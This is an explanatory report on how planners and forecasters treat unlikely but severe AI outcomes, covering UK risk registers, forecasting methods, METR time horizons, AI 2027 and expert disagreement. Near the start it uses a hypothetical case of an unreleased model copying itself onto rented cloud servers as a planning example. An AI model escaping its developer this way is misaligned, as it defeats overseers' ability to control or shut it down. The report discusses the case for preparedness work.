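# How forecasters and planners handle unlikely but severe AI outcomes

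## What low-probability, high-impact outcomes are and how governments rank them

A low-probability, high-impact outcome is an event that planners think is unlikely within their planning period but that would do very great harm if it happened. Standard examples are severe solar storms, dam failures and pandemics. Advanced AI has added others, such as that developers might lose control of a system, or that attackers might use one to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid. Experts disagree about how likely these events are, and about how a government should plan for something whose likelihood nobody knows well.

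*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI company has trained but not yet released a new model. The model copies itself from the company's systems onto rented computers at a cloud provider, where it keeps running. If a government thinks this is unlikely in the next few years, should it do anything about it now?

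Officials can do some of the work without a forecast. They can ask who would notice the copy, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and whether anyone has the legal power to get access to the cloud provider or order a shutdown. Asking these questions costs little, but filling the gaps costs more because it may take new law, trained staff and standing arrangements with cloud companies. The same money could go on flood defences, which the country will certainly need, so someone eventually asks how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be.

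### Probability, impact and expected loss

Probability is how likely an event is within a stated period, from 0% to 100%. Impact is the harm the event would do, measured in deaths, money or lost services. Expected loss is probability multiplied by impact, which gives the average harm per period if the same situation repeated many times.

An event with a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 1,000,000). A hazard that kills exactly 1,000 people every year has the same expected loss, but planners have reasons for treating the two differently.

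A country that loses a thousand people a year to one cause has the ambulances, hospital beds and statistics to deal with it, and its officials can see fairly soon whether a new safety rule works. With a rare hazard that could kill a million people, they would most likely see nothing for centuries and learn nothing, then face more casualties in one season than the health service could treat. Other systems would fail too, so a million deaths at once probably does more than a thousand times the harm of a thousand deaths. A defender of expected loss can fairly answer that the extra harm belongs in the impact figure, but someone then has to estimate it.

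The 0.1% is also less reliable than the thousand deaths, because it is a judgement rather than a count. If the true figure is 0.01%, the expected loss falls to 100 deaths a year; if it is 1%, the loss rises to 10,000. Errors of that size are common. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on national risk planning, found that likelihood estimates can be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, particularly where no statistics exist. It also found that governments have little incentive to spend on rare disasters, even though prevention is much cheaper than response.

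Small yearly chances add up. If an event has probability p each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the formula gives 0.5% over five years, 3% over thirty and 9.5% over a hundred. It holds only if p stays the same and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The first condition looks doubtful for AI because the systems change so fast. If the yearly chance started at 0.1% and doubled each year, the five-year figure would be about 3% instead of 0.5%.

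### Risk and deep uncertainty

In the strict sense, planners face risk when the parties agree on the probabilities, as an insurer and a homeowner might about flooding after a century of river records. They face deep uncertainty when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) makes much the same distinction for British policymakers and adds that collecting more data does not resolve deep uncertainty. Many real problems fall between the two. The escaped model is closer to deep uncertainty, since there is no long record of similar events to count.

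Forecasters still try to assign probabilities to such cases, and this report uses some of their terms. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. For the escaped model, it might be computer worms, security breaches at AI companies, or all the advanced models trained so far, and each gives a different starting probability. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten occurs. A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

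Calibration is hard to check for rare events. Events given a 0.1% chance should happen about once in a thousand such forecasts, so a fair test needs thousands of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The study is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some large surveys of AI researchers use a higher threshold, machines that outperform humans at every task, and a forecast for one threshold does not apply to the other.

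### Ranking by likelihood and impact

Governments usually list the threats, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and prepare most for those that rank highest. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". Britain's version is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), an internal government document with a public edition, the National Risk Register. The latest register, from July 2026, lists 87 standalone risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

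The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, published with the 2023 register, explains the procedure. The department responsible for each risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period. For floods and accidents, it uses data and models. For attacks, analysts combine the attacker's intent and ability with the target's vulnerability to produce one percentage. The department also scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and officials combine these into a single impact score. Outside experts challenge the results.

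Officials then plot every risk on a grid. The 2026 likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each step is about a factor of five, so a risk one band lower must cause about five times as much harm to have the same expected loss. A risk's position on the grid affects how officials plan for it. Under an earlier version of the method, risks in the red zone were likely to get their own plans, while officials could cover many of the others with generic plans for shared consequences, such as power loss or mass casualties.

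This procedure is valuable because money is limited and every department has to write down its estimates in a form that others can compare and attack. It works least well for risks that are unlikely but extremely harmful. The worst-case scenario leaves out the most unlikely variants before anyone scores it. The impact scale stops at 5, so a disaster ten times as deadly as one that already scores 5 gets the same score. The House of Lords committee concluded that the process was biased against these risks.

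### The two-year horizon and the 1-in-100,000 floor

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that lie beyond a two-year horizon or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years, and that the novel dangers of advanced AI are risks of this kind. The official documents support part of this argument.

The horizon was two years when the Lords committee reported in 2021. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended it by arguing that analysts can say more about a short period than a long one. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the same committee that a two-year outlook gives the wrong answer. The Cabinet Office has since moved to five years for non-malicious risks and kept two for malicious ones, because malicious threats change faster. The 2026 guide has the same split.

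It is unclear whether the two-year or five-year period would apply to the escaped model. It is not an ordinary accident, but the method for scoring malicious risks starts with an attacker's intent. The choice of period could change the model's score. A yearly chance of 0.1% comes to just under 0.2% over two years, which is in the lowest band, and about 0.5% over five years, which is in the next band up.

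The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published pages from an NSRA method document of the two-year era that set a probability floor for including a risk. In general, there must be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 probability of the event "in the next year", which is 0.001% a year, or about 0.005% over five years. (A later line in the document refers to the next one to two years and misprints the percentage as 0.00001%.) An attack can qualify without meeting the floor if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. Risks that fall short go "under review", and a risk can be left out if there is too little evidence to assess it. The Cabinet Office's 2023 account of the method gives no numerical floor, so the floor may no longer apply in this form.

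A floor of 1 in 100,000 a year can hardly be what keeps AI out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or some two thousand times the floor. The study's bar for catastrophe is lower than the word suggests, since either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion qualifies, and the estimates are judgements that can't be checked against a track record. Even a large discount would leave them far above the floor.

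Classification is the more likely obstacle. British officials separate acute risks, which are sudden and need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which do gradual damage. They classify AI as chronic. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios of losing control of AI, the minister Dan Jarvis replied, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate analysis of long-term risks covered it. Departments must also show how AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for, such as cyber attacks. The chronic label suits slow effects on jobs or public trust, but a model that escaped and had to be found within days would be an acute risk by the government's own definition.

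### Influenza and COVID-19

The best-documented failure of this kind of ranking concerns pandemic influenza, which topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020. According to the House of Lords committee, officials scored both pandemic flu and new infectious diseases at four out of five for likelihood in the 2017 edition. They expected flu to cause between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. They expected new diseases, a category that included novel coronaviruses, to cause symptoms in several thousand people and up to 100 deaths. Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chair, put the COVID-19 death toll at about 211,000 when he opened a debate on its report in January 2023 (House of Lords, 2023).

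The likelihood score was reasonably accurate, but the impact estimate for new diseases was too low by a factor of about two thousand. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that the Covid-19 Inquiry attributed the underestimate to officials using SARS, a coronavirus that spread much less easily, as the model for everything other than flu. The toll fell within the range for influenza, so a government that was ready for a bad flu pandemic had planned for roughly the right scale.

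But it focused on the wrong disease. People with COVID-19 could infect others without feeling ill, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that the preparations were ineffective because they failed to anticipate this. Isolating the visibly sick is not enough to control such a disease; a government also needs mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes an official whose job included pandemic preparedness as saying that nobody had discussed quarantine or track and trace with her. Separate groups of officials planned for influenza and for other dangerous infections, and the inquiry found that too little had been done to connect their work.

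Better forecasting alone might not have saved the plan. In 2016, four years before COVID-19, health officials ran Exercise Alice, based on a hypothetical large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. The lessons they recorded included quarantine, protective equipment and community sampling, so the government already had a useful written scenario and a list of what it would need.

Planners draw different lessons from cases like this, and they hold four competing views on what to do about AI. One is that governments should estimate the probabilities of rare outcomes and refine those estimates, because any budget already implies a guess about how likely they are. Another is that governments should write several detailed scenarios without probabilities and test each policy against all of them. A third, from Mengesha and colleagues, is that governments should build response capabilities, meaning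 things a state can do in a crisis, that are useful in many different futures. The most cautious view is that when the worst outcome is terrible enough, it should decide the policy even if it is very unlikely.

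## How the pace, form and direction of AI progress are forecast

Planners need some idea of what AI systems will be able to do. Forecasters face three separate questions: when AI will reach a given level of ability (pace), what kind of system will have that ability (form), and which abilities will come first (direction). The system could be, for example, a chatbot that answers one person at a time or a large team of AI agents that work for days without supervision.

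Officials worried about a model escaping would want forecasts of the pace, form and direction of AI progress. Pace determines how long they have before a model could copy itself out of a company. Form affects how they would search for it, because a model that needs thousands of specialised chips can run in far fewer places than one that fits on a single machine. Direction matters because a model that could break into computers but was bad at planning might escape but be easy to find.

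A forecast of pace also has to specify which stage of progress it predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in ordinary products and when it has measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. An escaped model could do harm at the earliest stage, before the company had sold it to anyone.

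Most forecasting methods are about the pace of AI progress. Surveys and crowd forecasts can also cover its direction if they include questions about separate abilities, and measured trends can do so if they include several kinds of task. Only detailed scenarios are of much use for forecasting its form.

### Expert surveys

Survey researchers define a milestone and ask people who work on AI either for the probability that it arrives by a given year or for the year by which it has a given probability of arriving. They combine the answers, usually into a median. In a large 2023 survey, for example, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

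The median is a poor guide to unlikely paths. Suppose nine out of ten people give a 1% chance that AGI arrives by 2028, and the other person gives 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. A planner can't tell from either figure that one person in ten thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then, so planners who care about fast progress need the whole spread of answers.

Survey respondents know the technology, but none has a track record of predicting AGI. Small changes in question wording can move their answers by ten years or more. Sarma and colleagues also describe a "moving horizon" in past predictions, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. However, this finding comes from a limited set of predictions, and in recent surveys the predicted wait for AGI has shrunk by more than the time that passed between surveys.

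### Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus publish questions, each with a closing date and exact rules for deciding the answer. The platform combines the probabilities that participants enter and revise as news comes in. On a prediction market, people trade contracts instead. If a contract pays £1 when an event happens and costs 20p, traders collectively give the event about a 20% chance.

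Crowd forecasts reflect news much sooner than yearly surveys, and Metaculus has a good calibration record on the questions that have closed. In 2020, its median date for AGI was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. But Metaculus has to define AGI in a way that a referee can check, which usually makes AGI easier to achieve. Sarma and colleagues think this probably biases the dates early compared with surveys that use broader definitions.

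Slow paths get little attention from traders because the money is tied up for so long. Someone who is certain that AGI will not arrive before 2060 may have to wait until 2060 to collect. Unlikely events have a different problem, which comes from the scoring. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

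Brier score = (forecast − result)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Two forecasters might give an event chances of 1% and 0.1%. If the event does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, both nearly perfect. If it does, they score 0.98 and 0.998, both very poor. The scores barely differ in either case, even though the tenfold difference between the forecasts could decide whether a government prepares. Logarithmic scoring penalizes the second forecaster more heavily, but only if the event happens.

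### Models built on computing power

Other forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, often starting from estimates of the human brain's computing capacity. They then project how fast chips will get cheaper, how much companies will spend and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computation required. They forecast AGI for the year in which the available computation reaches the required amount.

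Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times the computation of today's largest training run, and the effective supply, counting better algorithms, grows tenfold each year. AGI then arrives in three years, because 10³ = 1,000. If it needs 100,000 times the computation, it arrives in five. With fourfold growth, it arrives in about five years in the first case and eight in the second. A hundredfold mistake about the requirement therefore moves the date by only two or three years, as long as growth continues. If investors stop paying for larger data centres, AGI could be delayed by decades.

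The best-known model of this type is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), which gave a median of about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analysts put newer figures for computing and algorithms into such models and got central estimates around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, and the better systems that result take over more of it. Under many of his assumptions, the step from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace researchers takes only a few years.

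These models handle fast and slow paths more explicitly than surveys do. The forecaster gives each input a range, runs the model many times with different values, and counts how many runs reach AGI by a given year. If 3% of runs reach it by 2028, the forecast is a 3% chance of AGI by then. But every run follows the same equations, so a war over chip factories, a ban on large training runs or a new kind of algorithm gets no probability unless someone has built it into the model.

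### Extrapolating a measured trend

A simpler method is to measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against time and extend the line. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they estimated how the success rate falls as the tasks take people longer, then found the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may take much more or less time.

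The UK government cites horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew about 180-fold in 23 months. That is about 7.5 doublings, or one roughly every three months.

The same arithmetic gives a date for any longer task:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8, doublings. That would take about 11 months if the horizon doubles every three months, 15 months if it doubles every four and 27 months if it doubles every seven.

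The 12 hours is itself uncertain. It is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only estimated how long a person would need. Counting from the model's release in early February 2026, month-long tasks arrive on these dates:

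| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 7 months | December 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |

Uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as uncertainty about the speed. Every date in the last column has already passed, so they could be checked if anyone could measure such long horizons precisely. METR's latest update, from November 2026, added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult.

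Planners could use a doubling time of seven, four or three months for AI time horizons. Seven months is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2024. Four months is closer to the recent trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The three-month figure is the least certain because it uses only two models. Even if the earlier model's 4-minute horizon is exact, a true horizon of 5.3 to 66 hours for the later model implies a doubling time of 3.6 to 2.3 months.

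In late 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times, including those for tasks that nobody had managed to finish. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and one plausible kind of systematic error could more than double or halve them.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Using 228 tasks and 26 systems, he found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This further weakens the three-month figure, because nearly three of the 7.5 doublings since March 2024 came in the easy stretch between 4 and 30 minutes,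 and there is no similarly easy stretch between 12 hours and a month.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 revision, argues that the recent speed is temporary. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes much of this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Companies have been raising the share of their computing power they use for this, and once the share is large it cannot keep growing at the same rate. The essay forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. However, AI systems now help build their successors, which could make each doubling take less time than the last.

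Forecasters who extrapolate a trend usually allow for uncertainty by giving a range around it. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought these forecasts were much too conservative. A range like hers covers ordinary variation around a trend, but forecasters have to judge separately how likely the trend is to break, with little help from past data.

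### What time horizons leave out

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so an employer who wanted 99% reliability would have to wait longer than the table suggests. An attacker might not have to wait, because someone trying to break into a thousand networks could fail at half of them and still get into hundreds. The same horizon can therefore make AI seem closer to replacing workers than it is, and further from helping criminals.

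The tasks are also mostly ones with a clear, checkable result. METR's November update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

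This is some of the best evidence available on the direction of AI progress. It suggests that AI will be able to write software and find security flaws well before it can choose a good research programme. But no one knows how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and people who accept all the data in the chart can still disagree about that.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

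Time horizons mostly describe released models, and a company's unreleased models may be well ahead of those. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

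The public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before is an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

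METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI systems could not yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at the company saw early signs that this might change.

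Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast the algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

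Every version of the public analysis gives a figure above 1, which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up. The evidence that it has doubled its pace is weaker, and readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. The secret material may not settle the matter either, since METR described much of it as open to several plausible interpretations. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would fit a single sudden jump with no lasting change of speed. That explanation no longer fitted once METR used its inside access to add the unreleased models.

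### Detailed scenarios and AI 2027

A scenario is a detailed, consistent account of one possible future, whereas all the methods so far produce a number or a date. The most influential AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents gradually take over its research.

AI 2027 is a scenario that was written in stages. The first draft described the period up to mid-2025, then what would follow from it, and so on until it reached an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. The scenario drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which people act out a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending to be finished was a race between developers. Another, in which the developers slow down, was added later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly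 the same starting point.

Working step by step makes forecasters describe the form and direction of AI progress, which a survey asking for the year of AGI cannot capture. In the opening section, set in mid-2025, AI assistants for ordinary consumers are clumsy and unreliable, while specialised agents are already changing coding and research out of public view.

Any detailed scenario is unlikely as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers easily forget this because each added detail makes the scenario more vivid as well as less probable. The title of AI 2027 also misled people. When it was published, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it, and the long tail of later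 dates pulls the median past the most likely year.

Several of the same forecasters also maintain a mathematical model of AI progress, which they update every few months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. They mainly forecast when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This is a higher bar than AGI as defined here, because the AI must beat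 top experts at virtually every task.

They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
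- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027.
- Extending what employees report about how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from a single company and METR's assessment was the largest influence on the forecasters' final judgement. The last method also relies on a small set of model runs that had counted as extreme until that month. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. If the true speed-up is near the low end of METR's range, the 4% event has not happened and the model may not have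 been wrong.

The size of the revision may matter more to a planner than the new date. Careful forecasters considered a fast path very unlikely in August, but by November it had become their central expectation. Most governments need more time than that to write a plan.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also become good at making forecasts. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with people on yes-or-no questions. A program generates half the questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so an AI system cannot have seen it in its training data. Once the outcomes are known, the institute calculates Brier scores, adjusted for how hard the questions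 were.

In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101 (lower is better). From the trend, the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, it reported that AI models had probably matched the superforecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI also equals or beats top human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a regular tournament. The leading AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems from start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

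Officials can put thousands of questions to an AI system, but only a few to a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer each one. Whether the AI system's answers deserve as much trust depends on the type of question. The evidence that AI systems match superforecasters covers only questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. It also reveals little about very small probabilities, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%.

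Governments often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious AI accident would be if a licensing law passed. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed think the systems have improved but are still behind superforecasters. A new test is due within months.

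Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would do. A government might pass a licensing law because it had already seen warning signs, in which case accidents would be more common after such laws even if the laws prevented some. To find the law's effect, a forecaster has to hold everything else fixed, and nobody can rerun history to check the answer. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

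Questions about AI itself are the least settled. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. Some experts doubt that this reveals any special weakness, because the misses are not independent. One year of unexpectedly fast progress makes forecasts too low on dozens of AI questions at once, so a long list of failed forecasts may amount to only a few real surprises, though all of them were in the same direction.

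## How far experts disagree about AI, and why

Forecasters who have seen AI exceed their expectations still predict very different dates for AGI, and they disagree even more about how dangerous it would be.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth round (Wave 8), they answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counted as AGI only if it was on general sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on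 at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date is a conditional forecast. The typical expert thought the condition was 80% likely to hold and, if it did, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. That works out to about a 40% chance overall by 2050, rising to 50% only around 2057, though multiplying medians like this is approximate. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is. The spread between experts could be much wider or narrower.

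Another LEAP question shows the size of their disagreement more clearly. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026. One event can't prove that a 30% forecast was wrong, but this one came 14 years before the deadline.

The forecasters behind AI 2027 differ even more from the typical panel member. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Wave 8 used a similar definition, if anything one slightly easier to meet, and the typical expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Definitions can't explain a gap that large. Some of it may come from when the forecasts were made, since the panel answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

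Superforecasters used to be more cautious than experts about AI progress, but they no longer are. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts and superforecasters both expected that, at the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would be about three and a half hours long. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

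The two groups also agree about the size of AI's effects. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, while superforecasters gave them 34% and 8.5%.

### How wording changes the date

Some of the spread in published dates comes from how the questions are worded. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task should also be able to do every job. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

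In the 2023 survey, the date for AI being able to do every task was 2047, while the date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Respondents perhaps pictured a computer program when they read about tasks, and nurses and plumbers when they read about labour. Whatever the reason, the dates depend so heavily on which question was asked that a planner can't take either as the opinion of the field. The direction of change is more reliable. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 for every task and 2164 for full automation.

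### Forecasts of how dangerous AI will be

The most thorough attempt to compare views on the danger from AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who specialized in AI or in other fields such as nuclear weapons and biology. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams, and could win money for persuasive arguments.

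Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so on the long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. People who are good at this also tend to do well on short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether they are better at forecasting decades ahead.

The median estimates for AI are below. A global catastrophe means an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive, or about 800 million.

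| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), four months of argument did little to close these gaps, and few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Differences in knowledge of AI would not explain that pattern, so part of the gap probably reflects different views of how fragile the world is in general.

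The experts were also an unusual sample. About half of them dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure may therefore be higher than a typical AI researcher would give.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was about 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different example probabilities beside the question. Superforecasters and experts are probably less affected, but the organisers had not expected the effect and did not test them for it.

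The superforecasters and the experts disagree about AI's danger partly because they expect AGI at different times. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. The experts gave about 3% even without that assumption. Both groups nonetheless gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among the risks.

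### The 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts

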